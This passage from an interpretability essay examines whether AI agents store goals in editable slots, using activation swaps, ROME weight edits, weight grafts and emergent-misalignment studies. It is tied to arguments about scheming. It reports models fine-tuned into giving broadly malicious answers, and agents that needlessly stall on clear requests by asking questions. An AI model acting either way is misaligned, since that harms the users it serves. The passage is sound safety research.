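This is quite good evidence of downstream use, since the model had to find new words that suited a new ending. But the planned word is a subgoal, like the doorway on the way to the red ball. The broader aim of the couplet was to rhyme, and one of the first lines ended in "light", which doesn't rhyme with "green". The edit overrode the aim of rhyming without replacing it with another aim. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes.

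In another set of swaps, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. By exchanging different features, they could make it give a synonym, give the opposite of "hot" or answer in a different language. Features taken from English prompts worked in all three languages. However, changing "opposite" to "synonym" took six times the activation that the synonym features had in their own prompt, and began to work at about four times. An edit that large looks more like pushing the model strongly toward synonyms than replacing one stored value with another.

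*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later paper from Anthropic, describes a method that assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction, based on how activity along it affects the chance of the model producing that word now or later. To swap two concepts, the researchers read the activation's coordinates along the two directions, exchange them and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the coordinates were 7 for "Texas" and 1 for "California", they become 1 and 7. The existing coordinates determine the size of the edit, so the researchers don't have to choose a strength. The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which would exclude most goals worth worrying about.

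### Dormant pathways

A swap can change behaviour in the intended way through a part of the network that plays no role in normal runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first, which they call disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

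Suppose we swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two axes, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the third activation. This happens because the disconnected first activation differs between the runs, and the swap carries that difference into the dormant second activation, which affects the output.

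Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", and it relies partly on a signal about which name came first. Earlier work had traced this signal through attention heads and found no significant contribution from the perceptron at layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to learn a direction for the signal inside that perceptron, and another in the residual stream after it. In the middle column below, 0% means no change and 100% means the average log-odds between the two names fell to zero.

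| What the patch replaced | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the perceptron's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

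Copying only the perceptron's direction had a large effect, although copying all of the perceptron's activations did not shift the output the same way. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Many directions in the perceptron can have a disconnected part, because it has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, and at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions therefore can't affect anything later.

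Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented alignment search, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the third activation in the toy network also fails the test, although everyone agrees that it is responsible for the output. After they removed its disconnected part, the swap raised the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. They argued that activations generally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, and that a faithful representation may well include some of that variation.

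However, removing the disconnected part also shortened the direction, and their calculation didn't restore its length. At full length, the remaining direction gives an output of 5 again. The dormant direction has the same remainder, so it also gives 5, and we can't tell from the toy network which side is right. The GPT-2 results are less vulnerable to this problem because, according to the reply, Makelov and colleagues' code did restore the length.

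Wu and colleagues had a stronger reply to the GPT-2 result. Flipping 4.2% of answers counts as failure by their usual standard, so nobody using that standard would have claimed to find the signal in the perceptron. In their own replication, a learned direction scored 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the perceptron. Makelov and colleagues had defended the log-odds measure because several components may each contribute part of a signal. Wu and colleagues answered that log-odds can move a long way towards zero without changing any answers, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They also objected to another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, which learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

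A dormant pathway is as good as any other for controlling an agent, but it is a serious problem when testing whether the agent has a goal slot, because redirecting the agent through a pathway it doesn't normally use gives no evidence of where its normal target is stored. The two sides agree more in practice than their language suggests. Both find the name signal in the residual stream, and a tester who requires high success rates on new examples would have dismissed the perceptron.

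### When the search produces the effect

Dormant pathways are one case of a wider problem with learned subspaces. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed that copying a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than copying the whole activation. On the CausalGym benchmark, alignment search scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation.

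They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. If copying the whole activation raises the log-odds by 4 and copying only the part along a learned direction raises them by 6, copying the rest must lower them by about 2. The larger effect doesn't mean that the learned direction isolates the concept more cleanly, because training that rewards larger effects will select directions that exclude the parts of the activation with opposing effects.

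Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that the swap was trained to reproduce the effect that the network itself produces when its input changes. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess at the point just before the output. Deeper inside the network, swaps trained with the usual objective had effects even at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. A search for a goal could likewise lead researchers to report a target at a layer that doesn't hold it. Copying the whole activation requires no training, so every report of a learned swap should also give the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place.

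More flexible searches can perform even more of the computation that should happen in the network, as with the unrestricted mappings that Sutter and colleagues fitted to language models with random weights. In the grid of rooms, a sufficiently flexible mapping, unlike a linear one, could take a red-lamp activation, compute the route to the blue ball and return whichever activation makes the agent take the first step. The swap would then succeed even in an agent that acts only from habit.

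Linear searches can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues ran theirs on random networks that performed at chance. The search achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but its score rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more accidental structure to exploit. One way to address this is to measure how simple a mapping can be and still work. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for perfect swaps became simpler as training progressed. If a simple mapping works on the trained agent and only a complicated one works on an untrained copy, the difference must come from something the agent learned.

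### Interpreting a swap alongside a full patch

The best comparison for a swap is a full patch at the same layer and token, with a donor that differs from the recipient only in its target:

| Full patch | Swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The subspace carries the target and later layers use it |
| Works | Fails | The subspace misses part of the encoding, or the encoding changes with the layout |
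| Fails | Works | The search has found a dormant pathway or exaggerated a weak effect |
| Fails | Fails | The target is elsewhere, or other copies of it restore the old value |

When the full patch works and the swap fails, the tester can first enlarge the subspace and, if that doesn't help, compute a separate subspace for each layout. If each of these works only in its own layout, the network does store something about the target, but mixed with the map, so no single edit will replace the goal in every layout. This is better evidence against a separately stored goal than the result in the last row, where the patch and the swap both fail. The small-subspace swap in gpt-oss-20b's grid world never produced the intended move, but that failure is hard to interpret because even copying whole activations there seldom produced it.

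When both edits work, the remaining check is whether later computation uses the new target. If it does, the agent's route should change when the blue ball moves or a door closes. An agent that passes has a separable target, at least among the targets tested, though it might still be choosing between two sets of habits.

A swap can also address that doubt by writing values that no lamp has ever produced. If the network encodes the colours of balls on its map in the same format as its target, the tester can copy the code for green from the map into U. If the agent then fetches the green ball, it has a slot that accepts new entries, which the argument about scheming requires. The experiments above don't settle whether the slot accepts new entries, because they wrote only values that the network had already produced on other inputs.

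## Rank-one edits to the weights

An edit to a weight matrix changes every later run, whereas an edit to activations has to be repeated on each run. Weight edits are also closer to what the argument about scheming assumes, because training can change a network's goal only by changing its weights. The simplest weight edit is a rank-one edit, which adds one new direction to a matrix's output, scaled by how closely the input matches a chosen key vector.

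### A weight matrix as a store of values

Each perceptron in a transformer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream into a long list of hidden activations. The second, W, turns these into the output added to the stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated W as a store in which a pattern of hidden activations k is a key and the output Wk is its value. When the model processes "Space Needle", for example, the key encodes that name, and the value might include a direction meaning "in Seattle", which later layers can use.

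If all the keys had length 1 and stood at right angles to each other, a matrix could return every value exactly:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Each product in this sum is a rank-one matrix. If the keys were orthogonal unit vectors, v₁k₁ᵀ would output v₁ for the key k₁ and zero for the other keys. Real keys overlap and far outnumber the matrix's dimensions, so changing the value for one key usually changes the outputs for others.

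### Deriving the update

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, is Meng and colleagues' method for limiting this disturbance. Suppose W should return v for the key k, and write the new matrix as W + D. The requirement is then

Dk = v − Wk

Many matrices D meet it, and we want the one that changes the store's other outputs least. If the columns of K are the existing keys, the edit changes their values by DK. The total squared change is

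|DK|² = tr(DCDᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix C records how strongly each pair of hidden activations occurs together. To minimise the change subject to the requirement, we introduce a vector of multipliers λ and set the derivative of ½tr(DCDᵀ) − λᵀ(Dk − v + Wk) with respect to D to zero. This gives DC = λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, it follows that

D = λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

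Putting this into the requirement gives λ(kᵀC⁻¹k) = v − Wk, which fixes λ. The edited matrix is therefore

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Meng and colleagues derived the same formula by assuming W was already the best least-squares fit to its keys and values, but the derivation above doesn't need that assumption. They estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k. The edit therefore acts like a steering vector that is added at full strength when the input is the key k.

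### A two-by-two example

Suppose the perceptron in the grid-of-rooms agent has two hidden activations. One is 1 whenever a lamp is on, and the other is 1 only when the lamp is blue. The key for a red lamp is then (1, 0), and the key for a blue lamp is (1, 1). Writing matrices row by row, let

W = [3, −3; 0, 3]

This returns (3, 0), the red target, for a red lamp and (0, 3), the blue target, for a blue lamp. We want a red lamp to return (0, 3) as well, so v − Wk = (−3, 3). If the two lamps are equally common,

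C = [2, 1; 1, 1] and C⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 2]

up to a constant that cancels. Then C⁻¹k = (1, −1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1, and the edited matrix is

W′ = [3, −3; 0, 3] + [−3, 3; 3, −3] = [0, 0; 3, 0]

A red lamp now returns (0, 3), and a blue lamp still returns (0, 3). If we had ignored C and added (v − Wk)kᵀ, the red lamp would have returned (0, 3), but the blue lamp would have returned (−3, 6). With only two keys in two dimensions, the formula can leave the other key's output unchanged, but in a real network it can only keep the total change to the other keys' outputs small.

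### From facts to goals

To edit a fact, Meng and colleagues computed k by placing each of 50 short random passages before the subject's name and averaging the hidden activations at the name's last token. They used gradient descent to find v, a perceptron output that would make the model complete a sentence about the subject with the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes to how the model completed "Space Needle is a". They then applied the formula to one matrix. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model always gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

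In the grid of rooms, the key would be the perceptron's hidden activations when the agent sees the red lamp that cues the goal, averaged over many layouts. The obvious new value, v, is the same perceptron's output under a blue lamp, because its size is one the network normally produces. If that value fails, the tester can instead optimise v over many layouts at once.

A rank-one edit changes the link between a cue and a target. In an agent with a goal slot, it would change what the network writes into the slot when the agent sees a red lamp. A lasting goal may have no such cue. The edit would then have to be keyed to something that occurs in every run, such as a token that opens every prompt, and would amount to adding a constant vector at that token.

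Facts are an imperfect model for goals in other ways too. Most editing research concerns facts because a fact divides neatly into a subject, a relation and an object, according to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026). General rules seem to be laid out differently from facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the formula and description of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while particular instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15. A goal is probably more like a rule than a fact, because it has to guide decisions in many situations. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, state that fact editing does not transfer to a policy that depends on the whole context.

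### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored activations from a clean run at a few layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and how well edits there worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

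Those two figures exaggerate the point a little. ROME achieved an average score above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. Because every layer adds to the same stream, an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

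Later research has mostly confirmed this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same result in other models. This may be partly because tracing is unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing locates the same fact about the Eiffel Tower at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence is worded.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that tracing is at least roughly right on average, both in ordinary language models and in ones that fill in blanks in any order. In both kinds, tracing and editing pointed to the last token of the subject's name and to perceptrons in the early to middle layers. The layers where edits worked best overlapped with those that tracing identified but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring success directly. Their test was also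 easier than Hase and colleagues', because it averaged over facts instead of predicting the best layer for each one. Tracing therefore seems a reasonable guide to which token to edit, but it is safer to choose the layer by trying several.

The reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is stored, is no safer. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a steering vector at those heads made the model more truthful than adding one at 16 random heads. But when they optimised a rank-one edit at each set of heads, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning at every head. Editing a single head gave equally good results for 5 of 24 heads picked at random.

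Optimising a goal edit can therefore create a connection that the network didn't have. A tester who optimises v should run the same optimisation at random places in the network. If those edits redirect the agent equally well, the original edit's success is not evidence of where the agent's goal is stored.

### Whether consequences follow from an edit

Changing one answer is a small achievement if nothing else changes with it. Editing researchers refer to the consequences of an edited fact as ripple effects, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the standard tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Each test has a counterpart for a goal:

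| After giving Prince a new sibling | After changing the agent's target from red to blue |
|---|---|
| The profession of Prince's sibling becomes the new sibling's profession | The agent fetches a key if the blue ball is behind a locked door |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) also changes | The agent fetches the blue ball when it sees the red lamp only in a mirror |
| Prince's mother stays the same | The agent's map, and what it knows about red balls, stay the same |

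Edited facts tend to do badly on tests like these. Zavattari and colleagues report that the field has persistently found that edits fail to propagate. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that the association runs in only one direction. For example, editing the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't change the answer to "What is Seattle's iconic landmark?"

The key-value view suggests a reason for this failure. ROME attaches the new sibling to the hidden activations at the word "Prince". If the question mentions only the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model may identify Prince at a different token or a later layer, where the edited key never appears. The failure therefore doesn't rule out a separate record of the fact, because the model may have another copy that the edit didn't change. Similarly, a goal edit that works only for the original cue wouldn't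 rule out a separately stored goal.

One remedy is to include the consequences in the optimisation. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this with two lists for each edit, one of related facts that should change and one of related facts that should stay the same. If the US president changes, the first lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should not. This is sensible for keeping a model up to date, but it would spoil a test for a goal slot, because the new plans have to follow from the edit without the experimenter optimising for them. A tester who uses this method should judge the edit only on kinds of plan that were left out of the optimisation.

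Some researchers instead use "ripple effects" for unwanted changes. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), the term includes changes to facts that seem unrelated to the edited one but have similar internal representations. The ROME formula predicts some of these changes, because the output for an input x changes in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹x. A tester can compute that number for green lamps, doors and walls before running the agent.

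### Edits to judgements and preferences

Apparently no one has published a rank-one edit that replaces what an agent pursues. The closest experiments concern moral judgements. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL associate actions with unusual judgements, such as cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Across 1,200 edits, the model almost always gave the new judgement for the original wording. The success rate was 79% with the verb reworded and 27% with the action reworded. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, scored 93% and 86% on these two rewordings.

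Ripa and Davies's results don't establish their suggestion that models may distribute moral reasoning more widely than facts. They used the action as the key, so rewording it can produce a different key. The usual paraphrase test for facts avoids this problem by keeping the subject's exact wording. The fairer comparison is between 96.4% for facts and 79% for judgements, a much smaller gap. The results do illustrate a practical difficulty with cues, because an edit that changes an agent's goal for only a quarter of the ways of describing a task has hardly retargeted the agent.

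Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, came closer to editing behavior. They used a description of a dilemma as the subject and the model's choice as the object. ROME and fine-tuning reliably changed the choice in the edited dilemma, and a single edit could also make the model's answers to other dilemmas more or less moral. The edit may have changed a motive behind many choices, or it may have made one style of answer more likely everywhere. We can't tell which from accuracy on other dilemmas.

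Work on editing preferences also comes close to editing a model's goal but falls short. *PersonaEdit* (2026) describes a method for writing a user's preferences into a model, but these are facts about what the user likes, and the model's own aim of serving the user stays the same. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) examines whether an edit can instil an expert's way of evaluating things. The result was "often no, or only partially so", especially when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own.

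### Steering and editing the same agents

Zavattari and colleagues tried both steering and weight editing on language-model agents, but they edited the weights with LoRA rather than the ROME formula. They studied one persistent behaviour in five models, which was asking unnecessary clarifying questions. For example, when told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, the agent would ask which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. A good edit had to stop these questions without stopping the agent from asking when a request was ambiguous.

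Steering turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions across the five models. At one layer, the researchers changed the activation's value along a single direction, learned from episodes in which the agent asked needlessly and episodes in which it acted. To get this result, they had to move the value about twice as far as the average gap between asking and acting. Moving it only to the average for acting worked in 12 to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth, Phi-4.

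A different direction encoded whether the request was ambiguous. In four models, it showed that the agent had correctly recognised a clear request and asked anyway. Changing this belief in two of those models had almost no effect on the decision to ask. These agents therefore seem to store their belief about ambiguity separately from that decision, though a decision between two kinds of reply is not a goal.

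The weight-edit experiment trained each model on corrected examples in two ways, changing either all layers or only those where steering had worked. The standards for success were fixed in advance, and the whole procedure was run on three sets of data for every model except Gemma, which had one.

| Model | Edit to the layers where steering worked | Edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 | Failed all 3: too few legitimate questions |
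| gemma-2-2b | Failed: never asked anything | Passed |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed all 3: too few legitimate questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed all 3: asked far too seldom | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

The researchers tested only one behaviour, and the outcome varied between models for reasons they couldn't find. They wrote down two rules for predicting which models the narrow edit would work on, and both failed on new models. Evidently, the layers where changing the activations controls this behaviour need not be the right layers for changing the weights, as Hase and colleagues found for facts.

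In Gemma, the number of layers edited determined what the model learned. An edit to 3 layers couldn't fit the corrections, and edits to 8 to 12 layers taught the model never to ask. Only an edit to 18 of its 26 layers taught it to stop asking when the request was clear and keep asking when it was unclear. A rank-one edit is narrower than any of these, so a tester in the grid of rooms should check whether the agent has learned one response for every case. If it now fetches the blue ball even when the lamp is green, it has learned a fixed bias towards blue.

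The researchers had also planned to edit another behaviour: in 45 to 67% of episodes, agents repeated a question that the user had just answered. This turned out not to come from the weights. In the two models they retested, it stopped completely once the software showed the agent its own earlier question. Checking what the agent can see takes much less work than editing its weights, so it is worth doing first.

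### What success or failure would imply

Suppose one edit, using a value copied from a blue-lamp run, makes the agent take efficient routes to the blue ball in new layouts without changing its responses to other lamps. Changing a single association would then have redirected the whole system, as goal realism predicts. We still couldn't conclude that the target is stored in the edited matrix, or rule out a mechanism that only selects between two sets of habits.

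The argument about scheming also requires that training could reach the new goal by small steps. A tester can examine this by applying only a fraction t of the edit:

W(t) = W + t(W′ − W)

In the two-by-two example, with half the edit applied (t = 0.5), the matrix returns (1.5, 1.5) for a red lamp, an even mixture of the two targets. If the agent fetches the blue ball more often as t rises from 0 to 1, training that rewarded the blue ball could plausibly follow this path. If instead the agent wanders at the halfway point, its goal may be replaceable by an edit but hard to replace by training, at least along this path.

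If the edit works only for some cues, the tester can count how many more edits the other cues need. An agent that stores its goal in a few copies should need only a few, while an agent made of habits should need more and more as the tester adds new kinds of room. But *PersonaEdit* cites earlier evidence that many edits cause forgetting and reduce performance, so the tester should also make the same number of edits to irrelevant cues and measure how much skill the agent loses from those alone.

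As with the other methods, an edit that has no effect at any layer is weaker evidence than one that has an effect. With a rank-one edit, the key may also be wrong, or the agent may be getting the lamp's colour through attention instead of the perceptrons.

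## Fine-tuning and transplanted weights

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network, is the most dependable way to change what a network pursues, but it reveals little about whether the goal is stored separately. An experimenter can reward the grid agent for fetching the blue ball under a red lamp and keep training until it does, which nearly always works. Training may have overwritten a stored colour or rebuilt the agent's habits one by one, and the agent can behave the same either way. Success helps distinguish these possibilities only if the experimenter limits training so tightly that it couldn't have rebuilt the habits.

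### Limits that turn fine-tuning into a test

The experimenter can limit the amount and location of training, for example by training the agent on the new reward for a few hundred updates in one corner of the grid, and then test it everywhere. If training changed a stored target, the agent should also fetch the blue ball in rooms where it never received the new reward. An agent that only learned habits should change its behavior mainly in rooms like those it trained in. The number of updates should be compared with a baseline, such as how many the same agent takes to learn a skill it lacks.

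A low-rank adapter limits the form of the change instead. LoRA, which Zavattari and colleagues used on their question-asking agents, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + AB

A has r columns and B has r rows, where r is the rank. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 1, training adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A is then a single column a and B is a single row b, so the output for an input x changes by a(b·x). Like a ROME edit, a rank-one adapter therefore adds a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the input, but gradient descent finds both a and b from examples.

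Higher-rank adapters also seem to act much like steering vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that trained adapters added at 40 tokens, half of them from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, unrelated to the training. Nearly all of the vectors lay along a single line. A tester should therefore compare the size of an adapter's output with that of natural changes in the activations, as with any steering vector.

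Grafting applies the limit after training. The experimenter fine-tunes a network without restricting its rank, then copies only a few of the new weights into the original:

θ_graft = θ_old + m(θ_new − θ_old)

In a weight transplant, the experimenter copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original model and leaves the rest unchanged. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and used gradient descent to choose which weights to transplant. Transplanting at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered about 95% or more of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Random sets of that size did much worse, as did the weights that had changed most. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, a widely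 used optimiser, no small set worked well unless they had penalised changes to the weights during training.

Panigrahi and colleagues transplanted skills, and a small update need not involve a goal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers, each of which scaled a fixed pattern of changes to the weights. The model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a new way of doing mathematics, so the update must have brought out ability that the model already had. A tight enough limit on an update therefore rules out the possibility that training built the ability from scratch, but the update may have brought out a skill rather than a goal.

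Sparse changes are weaker evidence than changes with few adjustable numbers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30% of the weights in all ten language models they examined, although nothing in the training encouraged sparsity. But the changes to almost every matrix were nearly full-rank, so they could still introduce a lot of new behaviour.

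### The Craftax agent

The most direct attempt to transplant goals is *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. Its author trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for 1 billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and it earns a reward for each achievement. Many achievements have prerequisites; mining iron, for instance, requires a stone pickaxe. The author hoped the game would encourage long-range reasoning that an experimenter could redirect toward different goals.

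The author first looked for goals in the activations, using linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the raw observation were just as accurate, because the surroundings and the inventory often make the best next action obvious. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. The author concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals.

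This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the grid of rooms, a probe on the raw observation would identify the target perfectly as long as the lamp was in view, whether or not the agent also stored the lamp's colour. The comparison shows only that a probe can be accurate without detecting a stored goal. It may rely instead on features of the scene that make the next action obvious, and steering with those features could fail even in an agent that stores its goal separately. The write-up also doesn't report which layers were steered or how strongly, and it gives no example of a vector that did affect this agent.

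Editing the weights worked much better. The author fine-tuned a separate copy of the agent on each of 12 new rewards for 50 million steps, with a heavy penalty on changing the weights. Four rewards were for killing one kind of creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), four for gathering one material (coal, iron, stone or wood), two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. The author then copied the most-changed weights from each fine-tuned agent into the original one. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fine-tuned agent, averaged over 1,000 episodes. This gives a retargeting score of about 1 if the fine-tuned agent's reward is treated as the maximum.

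The transplanted weights for zombies and skeletons overlapped considerably, as we might expect for goals that require similar fighting and exploring. Five fine-tuning runs for one reward, each with a different random seed, all shared many of the most-changed weights, whereas random sets would have shared essentially none. When the author transplanted the weights for two goals together, averaging any that both sets included, the agent mostly pursued both.

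The author thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range reasoning that could be directed at a new one. Fine-tuning for coal may only have strengthened habits that already helped the agent gather coal. The author found no common set of goal weights that could be redirected to any goal, but considered the results inconclusive about whether the transplanted weights evaluate goals in some way.

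The overlap supports this reading. If one part of the network held the goal, we would expect fine-tuning for cows and for coal to change many of the same weights to different values. Instead, the overlap seems to depend on which skills the goals share. The overlap between seeds is less informative because all five runs started from the same network. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights changed by reinforcement learning overlap far more than they would by chance, even between runs with different training data. Such runs may change the same weights because those weights are easy to change for any purpose.

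The success of such small grafts is less surprising given that the penalty during fine-tuning kept most weights close to their old values, so the few that moved had to produce the new behaviour. The grafts show that a sparse change can redirect this agent, but not that its goals were stored sparsely beforehand. A graft of fifty thousand weights could also contain quite a few new habits, so the goals that needed only a few hundred weights are more interesting. The experiment measured only the new reward, so the grafted agents may still have been pursuing the old achievements when no cow was in sight.

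This agent was also unlikely to have a goal slot. Its rewards followed the same rules in every episode, so it would have gained little from the overhead that Millidge describes.

### Emergent misalignment from a small adapter

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task and testing it on unrelated questions is similar to training the grid agent in one corner and testing it everywhere. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes and found that it gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code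 as material for a security course.

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and found that a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce broad misalignment. The usual test for such misalignment asks the model eight harmless questions many times. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least about 50 for coherence.

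The same group then looked for a shared cause in the activations. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the misaligned model's to get a direction, then removed that direction while the model answered. Nadaf gives their figures for a model with a rank-one update:

| What the researchers removed the direction from | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| The adapter's own output | 13% |
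| The activations at layer 24 | 4% |
| The activations at every layer | 0.25% |

Removing this direction from two models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. The directions extracted from different fine-tuned models were also similar, with cosines above 0.8 at nearly all layers. But the vector the adapter added had a cosine of only 0.04 with the shared direction. The adapter's effect on the activations resembled that direction only in later layers, where the cosine reached 0.42. The network's existing computations must have converted the adapter's small change into the general one.

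That is good evidence that one compact change can alter behavior in many settings, at least within one model family. But all of these models came from the same released checkpoint, so their agreement doesn't show that separately trained networks would share the direction. Newer work has found shared components as well as shared directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three fine-tuned versions of a smaller Qwen model and found that three attention heads were among the five most important in all of them. When they replaced the output of each model's five heads with the output from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training. Replacing random heads from the same layers had less effect. *Large Language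 Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that removing a sparse set of weights identified in one domain often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another.

The effect depends on details of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reran the single-adapter experiment with financial advice, alternating between bad and good advice, and reproduced the misalignment. When the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against further bad advice. After the researchers matched the lengths, further bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

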